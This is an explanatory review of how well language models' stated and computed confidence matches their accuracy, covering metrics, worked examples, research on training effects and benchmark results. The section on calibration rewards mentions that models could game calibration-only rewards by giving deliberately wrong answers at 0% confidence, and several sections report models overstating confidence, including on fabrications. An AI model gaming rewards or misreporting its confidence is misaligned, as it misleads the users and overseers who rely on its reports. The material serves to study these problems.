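# Calibration and uncertainty monitoring in deployed frontier language models

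## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

A predictor is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is calibrated at that level if it rains on about seventy of them. Similarly, a large language model is calibrated at 80% confidence if about 80% of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct.

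The usual measures of calibration come from weather forecasting, radiology and image recognition, and they apply to language models with little change. Choosing which number to use as the model's confidence is harder. A forecaster announces a single number, but a language model's confidence can be measured in several ways, and the results often differ.

### How a model arrives at a probability

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network takes in the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example in their textbook,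 *Speech and Language Processing*. With a vocabulary of only four words, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software usually picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Before computing the probabilities, the software divides every score by a setting called temperature. A low temperature shifts probability towards the leading token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The network and the text are the same in each case, so anyone who treats a token probability as a confidence needs to know the temperature used.

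Researchers mostly work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, because adding them is easier than multiplying many small fractions. The log-probability of "all" is about −0.82. If the next token is "the", with probability 0.77, its log-probability is −0.26, and the two-token sequence has a log-probability of −1.08, which is a probability of 0.34. Longer sequences get smaller probabilities simply because they have more tokens. A common correction is to take the T-th root of the probability of a T-token sequence, which here gives 0.58.

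Anyone can read all of these numbers from an open-weight model, because its developer lets people download the weights (the network's trained values) and run the model on their own machines. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and outsiders use it through an app or a programming interface (API). They see only what the provider chooses to return, which always includes text and sometimes includes log-probabilities.

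### Where the confidence figure comes from

The most direct source of a confidence estimate is the probability of the tokens that make up the answer. Stated confidence is a number or phrase, such as "80%" or "fairly confident", that the model writes when a user asks how sure it is. Sampling consistency is measured by asking the model the same question many times. If seven answers out of ten agree, the confidence is 0.7. Researchers also use other methods, such as training small classifiers on a network's internal activity, but these three matter most for hosted models.

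None of the three is necessarily the probability that an answer is correct. A token probability applies to a particular wording. If asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model may split its probability among "Darwin", "Charles Darwin" and "It was Charles Darwin", so each wording gets a low probability even though all are correct. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone deciding whether to accept an answer should use the combined probability of all answers with the same meaning. Sampling consistency approximates this if one counts answers by meaning, but a model can give the same wrong answer in every sample.

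Different measures of a model's confidence can diverge widely. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, sampling consistency and a classifier trained on internal activity in five small open-weight Qwen2.5 models, using factual and mathematical questions. Raw stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with the other signals (a rank correlation of 0.086, where 1 would be perfect agreement). A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which confidence measure was used, and ideally which prompt produced it.

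### The definition and a worked example

The standard formal definition is in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are right. This is a property of a large set of answers and does not show whether any single answer is right. It also cannot be checked exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and a finite test may contain only one answer at 0.8137, or none. In practice, evaluators group answers with similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the fraction of answers that are right.

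Suppose a model answers 100 questions and attaches one of three confidence levels to each answer.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 8.5 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 5.0 |
| All (mean 0.76) | 100 | 73 | 0.73 | +0.03 | 19.8 |

The model is overconfident in its surest answers, calibrated in the middle and underconfident in its least sure answers. A reliability diagram shows this by plotting confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal. For this model, the point for 0.9 is below the diagonal (overconfidence), the point for 0.7 is on it, and the point for 0.5 is above it (underconfidence). A weakness of the basic diagram is that it doesn't show how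 many answers each point represents.

**Expected calibration error.** ECE condenses the diagram into one number. For N answers in groups m of size nₘ,

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

For the 100 answers, this is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07. Guo and colleagues popularized the measure for neural networks and credited it to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues.

Comparing the overall averages would make the miscalibration look smaller. Mean confidence is 0.76 and accuracy is 0.73, a gap of 0.03, because underconfidence in the low-confidence groups offsets part of the overconfidence in the high-confidence groups. ECE takes the absolute value of each group's gap before adding, so overconfidence in one group cannot cancel underconfidence in another.

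Overconfidence and underconfidence can still cancel within a group, so ECE depends on how the analyst draws the groups. Putting all 100 answers into a single group lowers ECE to 0.03. The effect also appears in real data. When Ghosh and colleagues scored an internal classifier on 842 questions, its ECE was 0.050 with fifteen groups and 0.034 with ten.

Chance can also make a model look miscalibrated when groups are small. If the true rate were 50%, twelve right answers out of twenty would be well within the range expected by chance, so the apparent underconfidence in the example may not be real. The shortfall among the fifty most confident answers is harder to attribute to chance. Chance deviations in either direction add to ECE, so even a perfectly calibrated model will usually score above zero on a test of this size.

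**The Brier score.** This measure works answer by answer and needs no groups. With confidence cᵢ, and an outcome yᵢ of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

A right answer given with 0.9 confidence gets a penalty of 0.01, and a wrong one gets 0.81. The penalties for the 100 answers add up to 19.8, so the score, which is the average penalty, is 0.198. Lower scores are better.

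*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the measure. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and was worried about forecasters who shaded their forecasts to suit the scoring system. Scoring by squared error removes the incentive to do this. If the true chance of being right is q and the forecaster announces c, the expected squared error is (c − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when c equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ranged from 0 to 2. The version now common in machine learning is half of that.

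The Brier score mixes several things together, and a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates them:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each group lies from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers. For the 100 answers, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.0070 − 0.0061 + 0.1971 = 0.198. The penalty for miscalibration is slightly larger than the benefit of sorting the answers into three confidence levels, so the model would have scored slightly better, at 0.197, by giving every answer a confidence of 0.73.

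### Why calibration is not enough

A model can meet the definition of calibration without helping users find its wrong answers. If it writes "80%" after every answer and is right 80% of the time, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its wrong answers have the same stated confidence as its right ones.

What this model lacks is discrimination, the ability of the confidence figure to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers that clear a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers that clear it, for every possible threshold. The area has a simpler reading, which Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists. In their setting it is the chance that a reader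 rates a randomly chosen scan of a diseased patient as more suspicious than a randomly chosen scan of a healthy one, with ties counted as half. For a language model,

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻),

where c⁺ is the confidence of a random right answer and c⁻ that of a random wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) likens it to a bet that the right answer of the pair has the higher confidence. A value of 0.5 means winning as often as with a coin flip, and 1 means winning every time.

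The 73 right and 27 wrong answers in the example form 1,971 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 848 pairs, the wrong answer does in 438, and the two tie in 685. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (848 + 342.5) / 1,971, or about 0.60, which is weak. For the model that always writes "80%", every pair is a tie and AUROC is exactly 0.5.

A model can also be badly calibrated even when its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 80% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 on every right answer and 0.5 on every wrong one, its AUROC is a perfect 1, because a threshold of 0.55 separates the two groups. But its ECE is 0.42, which is very poor.

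Writers sometimes conflate calibration with discrimination. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues for calibration by comparing two models that are each right 90% of the time, only one of which flags its errors. Strictly, this is an argument for discrimination, because the other model could assign 0.9 confidence to every answer and be perfectly calibrated. The paper's own example of a constant 0.7 confidence, a few paragraphs later, shows this.

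Which property matters more depends on how the user uses the confidence values. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful of the two in deployment because it depends only on the order of the values. Estienne and colleagues also object to measures based on ranking alone. There is good reason for this view. Suppose checking an answer costs 15% as much as acting on a wrong one. A user who trusts the values will accept any answer with confidence above 0.85. In the example, the user accepts the top 50 answers, believing that about five are wrong. Ten are wrong, and checking all 50 would have cost only as much as 7.5 mistakes. The ranking was adequate for this purpose, but the user set the threshold in the wrong place because the confidence values were too high.

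A user with a set of past answers can find a good confidence threshold by trial and error, and then only the ranking of the confidence scores matters. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may not suit someone who sets the threshold this way. Miscalibrated scores are also easier to correct than a poor ranking, so a low AUROC is probably a more serious problem than poor calibration.

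On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all their signals, stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling consistency (0.037 against 0.070), but sampling consistency had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because its values clustered near the overall accuracy of 28%, much as with the model that always writes "80%". The models tested had at most 7 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

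Estienne and colleagues found more mixed results on 455 trivia questions with hand-graded answers. They compared stated confidence with the probability of the answer's tokens in four models, two of them hosted Google models. Token probability had the higher AUROC in all four, but ECE was lower for stated confidence in two models and for token probability in the other two. For Ministral 3 8B, a small model from Mistral, stated confidence looked better on ECE (0.159 against 0.306) and much worse on AUROC (0.658 against 0.880).

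Good scores on both measures can still mislead. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and tested a confidence estimate based only on the question's difficulty. The estimate had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such an estimate is useful for deciding which questions to send to an expert, but it can't help choose between answers to the same question because it gives them all the same value.

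Calibration scores can also mislead when used to compare models. The model that always writes "80%" has a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.198 of the worked example, because it makes fewer errors, even though its confidence carries no information about individual answers. Estienne and colleagues warn that when two systems give different answers, comparing their ECE, AUROC or Brier scores amounts to comparing results on two different datasets. Comparisons therefore need to report each model's accuracy alongside its calibration figures, as well as the share of questions it declined to answer (abstention), since the calibration figures exclude those questions.

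All of these measures also require a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is simple for multiple-choice questions or arithmetic but much harder for an essay or a legal memo, where Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that how to define correctness and confidence is an open problem. Trivia can also be hard to grade. Estienne and colleagues resorted to grading by hand because the automatic labels were often wrong.

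### Calibrating once and monitoring in service

Guo and colleagues brought calibration to wide attention in machine learning. They compared a small image classifier of a 1998 design with a much deeper modern network. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the modern one was more accurate but far too confident. Higher accuracy does not always come with overconfidence, however. *VOLTA* (2026) cites later work in which newer image models were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

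Guo and colleagues also tested ways to correct a model's confidence after training. Temperature scaling, the simplest, divides the scores by a single constant, as in text generation, but chooses the constant so that the probabilities fit a held-out set of questions. Histogram binning replaces the confidence of each group with that group's accuracy on held-out data. In the worked example, it would change 0.9 to 0.8, leave 0.7 unchanged and change 0.5 to 0.6. On those same 100 answers, ECE would drop to zero and the Brier score to 0.191. AUROC would stay at 0.60 because the order of the answers would not change.

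A developer can do this once, before release. The repair works only as long as new questions resemble the held-out ones, an assumption Guo and colleagues state explicitly. Suppose users start to ask harder questions, and only 30 of the 50 answers now marked 0.8 are right, while the other groups stay the same. ECE is then 0.10, worse than before the repair. The confidence figures are the same as at release, with a mean of 0.73. Accuracy has fallen to 0.63, but nobody can detect the drop without checking answers.

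An update to the model can have the same effect even if the questions stay the same. Both are forms of drift, a change over time in a service's behavior or in the questions it receives. Monitoring calibration means repeating the measurement at intervals on recent answers from the service, judging each time which ones were right. Judging the answers usually takes more work than collecting the confidence figures.

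## Does a model contain information about when it is likely to be wrong?

Checking answers is slow, so a model that could flag the ones most likely to be wrong would be useful. It can do this only if something in the network differs between its right and wrong answers. Researchers have looked for such a difference in token probabilities, stated confidence and the network's internal activity, and they usually find one. It doesn't identify every error, because some errors produce the same signals as correct answers. Training also changes it. Pretraining, in which a network learns to predict large amounts of text, tends to produce calibrated probabilities, but post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, often makes them less calibrated.

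### Early evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI developer Anthropic. The researchers tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them only pretrained. They began with multiple-choice questions and measured the probability the model gave to each option's letter. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse, because even the largest model was biased against choosing that option.

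Most real questions aren't multiple choice, so Kadavath and colleagues tried two other methods. In the first, called P(True), the model answers an open question and is then shown its answer with the question "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False". The probability it gives to "(A)" is its confidence. Without solved examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Examples helped, and so did showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them. For the 52-billion-parameter model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

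P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has proposed any answer. Estimating it takes extra training, so the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the network, with an added output, to predict the share that were right. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

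Results on other kinds of question were mixed. A model trained on trivia alone had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a story-completion test, where P(IK) was low for almost every question. Training on those tasks as well raised the LAMBADA AUROC to 0.853. A model could also learn to predict P(IK) from how hard questions are in general, without using information about its own abilities. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two equally capable models pretrained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so at least part of the signal was specific to the model.

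OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration before and after post-training, using the probabilities it assigned to answers to multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the post-trained model was noticeably worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report as evidence that calibration can suffer even while accuracy improves. They attribute the decline to instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer.

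Kadavath and colleagues had seen similar damage to calibration in their own RLHF models, and they mostly repaired it on three different tests by raising the temperature to 2.5. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the outputs that earn the most reward, much as a low temperature does, and raising the temperature spreads the probability out again. This result suggests that post-training had distorted the scale of the probabilities but left most of their information intact. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could undo.

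The reliability of option probabilities could also differ greatly between generations of models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers to US medical licensing questions were right 93% of the time when it gave them an average probability of 0.96. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They concern the probability a model assigns to a single answer letter without reasoning first. Current models usually write out their reasoning before answering and have had much more reinforcement learning, so the good calibration found in 2022 and the temperature correction may not apply to them.

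### Why pretraining helps and post-training can hurt

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, offers an explanation of why pretraining produces calibrated answers even though nobody designed it to. Pretraining penalizes a network for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on some set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from the top answer on those questions would reduce the penalty. A well-trained network should already have made such an easy improvement.

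Nakkiran and colleagues proved part of this argument, that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty. They conjecture that pretraining finds all the easy adjustments, and support this with weaker proofs and experiments.

The network can make this adjustment only if, before it writes the first word, it can estimate which answer it will give. This is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a mathematics problem that takes a page of working. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when a pretrained model answers directly. It makes no such prediction when the model reasons in writing first (chain of thought), or after reinforcement learning, which uses a different objective.

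More than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters tested whether models' confidence matched their accuracy. The experiments measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question and checking how often they had the same meaning. Pretrained models that answered directly were almost always well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, but many post-trained models were overconfident.

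Comparing three versions of Mistral 7B helps narrow down the cause. The pretrained version and a version trained to imitate example responses were both better calibrated than a third, which had also gone through direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Unlike preference optimization, imitation training uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining.

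Models can also be underconfident, as pretrained models were on school mathematics when they reasoned in writing. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it often won by a narrow margin because many individual attempts were wrong.

The chat format may contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user. It notes that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format, so they could not separate the effect of the format from that of the training.

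### What models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy

Further training can also improve a model's confidence estimates, as it did with P(IK). *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigated what the network learns from this training. The researchers trained ten small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi and Mistral families to estimate, before answering, their chance of answering correctly. The questions were multiple-choice and covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without written reasoning, which let the researchers compute two quantities exactly for every question.

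The first was accuracy, defined as the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The second was output consistency, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favor:

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if a single option has all the probability. It captures directly what sampling consistency estimates.

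Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out of the training data. Some of this gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the untrained models wrote a percentage, while the researchers read the trained models' confidence from a small added output called a probe.

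The trained confidence followed accuracy more closely on some questions and consistency more closely on others. In arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B was tested on easy multiplications after training on data that included harder multiplications and easy additions. Its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, where the test topics were further from the training topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The other models mostly showed the same pattern.

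The subject itself did not determine whether a model's confidence tracked accuracy or consistency. In models trained on arithmetic, confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but tracked consistency when Yax and colleagues tested the models on medicine or academic subjects. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer confidence tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49).

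Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favored option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong. A confidence estimate that follows consistency therefore cannot be used to distinguish a firm misconception from solid knowledge. It can still be used to identify questions on which the model is unsure, because the probabilities are spread out and consistency is low.

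On many of the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B had an accuracy close to zero because it reliably chose the same wrong option. Its trained confidence was high on many of these questions. The confidence never fell below 25%, the success rate of blind guessing.

Yax and colleagues argue that a network has no direct access to the truth. Its training text contains both true and false claims, and the network may reproduce both equally reliably. They compare tracking accuracy to the knowledge of an outside observer who has watched the model answer many questions and learned which topics it is good at. That knowledge doesn't extend to topics the observer hasn't seen. Information about consistency is available for any question, which would explain why the models learned to track it earlier in training and why this ability carried over to new subjects.

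The study tested only small models that could run on a single graphics processor, and the researchers had compressed them to save memory. Larger models that reason or look things up before answering might catch some of their consistent errors. Still, the finding gives a reason to distrust a model's high confidence on unfamiliar subjects, even if its developer trained it to be calibrated.

### Where stated confidence comes from

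The models in that study estimated their confidence before answering, but users normally ask for it afterwards. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind found evidence that the percentage a model then writes is neither improvised nor merely a reflection of how probable the words of its answer were. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, and repeated parts of the work on Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

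The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating that ended in a colon. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal activity at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows. If that activity already determines the rating, the network must have computed something like confidence before it processed the request.

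Several experiments supported this. In one, the researchers added activity typical of high or low confidence at the line break, and the model's stated confidence rose or fell accordingly. In another, they inserted the line-break activity from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swapping activity between two high-confidence questions had no such effect.

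Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the flow of information inside the network. Blocking the final colon's access to the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than a control intervention did. With a short prompt, blocking its access to the line break changed the rating in up to about 21% of cases. The network apparently forms an assessment just after the answer and retrieves it when the rating is due. They regard this as the main route but probably not the only one.

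The stored assessment contains more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. The researchers interpret the difference as evidence that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

The model's stated confidence is a separate evaluation of its answer, but it was slightly worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (AUROC of 0.71 versus 0.75).

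*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports a much worse result. In four families of open-weight models, stated confidence was moderate on questions that the models answered correctly and high on fabrications, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36. An AUROC below 0.5 means that confidence tended to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones, so a user who trusted it would do worse than one who ignored it. A reliably reversed signal still carries information, but users would have to know that it was reversed to benefit from it. Differences in the questions and models probably explain part of the conflict with the 0.71 for Gemma. The conflict also shows that an internal assessment of an answer does not guarantee a useful stated confidence.

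### How a reward can encourage calibration

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually works with a simple reward. The model gets 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that the model also states a confidence q, and that its answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The stated confidence q does not appear in this formula, so a model gets the same reward whether it writes "99%" after every answer or states its confidence accurately. Training therefore provides no incentive for accurate confidence. It also favors guessing over declining to answer, because declining gets a reward of 0, while even a wild guess has an expected reward above 0.

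Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward becomes

R = c − (q − c)².

A right answer with confidence q now earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

The expression in brackets is the expected Brier penalty, which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Substituting this gives

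expected reward = p² − (q − p)².

The second term penalizes misreporting and is zero only when q equals p. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. When q equals p, the reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also maximizes its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Calibration therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

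The correctness term is essential if training can change the model's answers as well as its stated confidence. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, while an answer with an accurate confidence of 60% would receive an average penalty of 0.24. Damani and colleagues warn that models could exploit earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, in this way.

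The choice of penalty matters too. The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stated with 60% confidence, would receive about −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence.

This describes what the reward favors, not what a network will learn. The derivation assumes the model can estimate p. If right and wrong answers produce the same internal activity, the best the model can do is state the average accuracy of such answers.

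### How far the gains carry over to new tasks

Damani and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained open-weight model. They trained one copy with the correctness reward and another with the combined reward, using 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from many of the training questions so that the training data would include cases that warranted doubt. They tested both copies on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

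| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The middle row shows what we would expect if the model claimed to be certain of every answer. The model's ECE on HotpotQA is 0.37, equal to its error rate, and its AUROC is no better than chance. The correctness reward ignores stated confidence, so it pushed confidence neither up nor down.

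The combined reward nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the model trained for correctness to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward still had an ECE of 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

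The gains carried over only partly to the six other datasets. ECE was about half that of the pretrained model, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 percentage points. AUROC barely changed, at 0.68 against 0.69, so the model could still rank its answers on unfamiliar tasks about as well as before. It also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

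A second experiment, with training on mathematics, had similar results. ECE was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for the correctness reward. A variant that first imitated written examples of uncertainty analysis reduced ECE on other subjects to 0.18, but its accuracy on those subjects fell to 43.8%, below the pretrained model's 47.8%.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, use a different target. They sample several answers to each training question and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. They convert this measure into a probability of error with Platt scaling, a standard method, using a set of questions with known answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for stating an uncertainty close to that probability. The answers stay fixed during training, so the method cannot affect accuracy.

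Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on trivia and general-knowledge questions, then tested on similar questions and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.07 on the similar questions and from 0.32 to 0.03 on GSM8K. A model trained with a Brier reward had an ECE of 0.16 on the similar questions but 0.33 on GSM8K, no better than the model before this training.

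This is a striking result for transfer, but it comes from one model and one unfamiliar dataset. The Brier version was also not the full method of Damani and colleagues, which trains the answer and the confidence together. On GSM8K, the two rewards gave almost identical AUROC values (0.667 and 0.669), so the advantage was entirely in the level of confidence, not in telling right answers from wrong ones.

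This target's success fits what Yax and colleagues found, since the spread of a model's answers is a signal that carries over to new subjects. It should also have the same weakness. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the samples agree, so the training target is low uncertainty even though the answer is wrong.

Methods that learn from a model's mistakes also have fewer examples to learn from as models improve. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, note that the best accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts to be hard for AI, rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of its release. They propose impairing a copy of the model, either by adding random noise or by making it unlearn easy material, then training a probe to recognize uncertainty in the copy and applying the probe to the original. In tests on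 open-weight models with 8 to about 14 billion parameters, this improved calibration on hard questions with little loss on easy ones. It is unknown whether the method would work on a leading model.

### What outsiders can check on hosted models

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from models whose weights the researchers could use. Anthropic and OpenAI studied their own models in 2022 and 2023, and later studies relied mostly on open-weight models, many with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Users of a hosted model can't attach a probe to it or alter its internal activity, so they can't repeat the experiments of Yax and colleagues or Kumaran and colleagues. They can measure whether its stated confidence is calibrated, but they can't tell whether its developer used a calibration reward. P(True) normally requires token probabilities, which most deployed models do not expose, according to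 Kumaran and colleagues.

The method of Nakkiran and colleagues is easier to apply because it needs only repeated answers to the same question and a way to group them by meaning. It can show whether a hosted model is calibrated in this sense. Showing that post-training caused any miscalibration would also require the pretrained version, which providers seldom offer.

Outsiders could also test the most worrying prediction, that a model's confidence is no lower when it consistently gives the same wrong answer. They would ask the hosted model each question many times and keep only the questions it always answers the same way. If the model's stated confidence is no lower on the wrong answers than on the right ones, it adds nothing to what repeated sampling already shows.

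## How well calibrated are current models when they state their confidence?

Anyone can ask a hosted model how sure it is, so stated confidence is the easiest kind for outsiders to test. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that models overstate their confidence on hard questions, and some find that they understate it on easy ones. The newest models in these studies are Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which researchers tested in August and September 2026. There appear to be no independent calibration figures yet for the stated confidence of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

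### Eleven models on six tests

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, preregistered their study, committing to its design and analyses in advance. They tested five reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1) and six chat models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). They ran the Llama models themselves and used the others through their providers.

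Four of the six tests consist of questions for the models to answer: true-or-false trivia (BoolQ), science (SciQ), logic puzzles from the US law school admission test (LSAT-AR) and reading comprehension from the SAT college admission test (SAT-EN). The models reasoned briefly in writing, then gave an answer and a probability that it was right. In HaluEval, the models instead received a ready-made answer, presented as their own, and estimated how likely it was to be right. About half of these answers were deliberate fabrications. The sixth test, LifeEval, which the researchers created, covers life expectancy. The analysis included only the questions that all 11 models answered in a usable format.

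Overall, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by nine percentage points. Averaged over the 11 models, the gap varied widely from test to test.

| Test | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | 86 | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval | 751 | 61% | 53% | +7 |
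| SciQ | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 |

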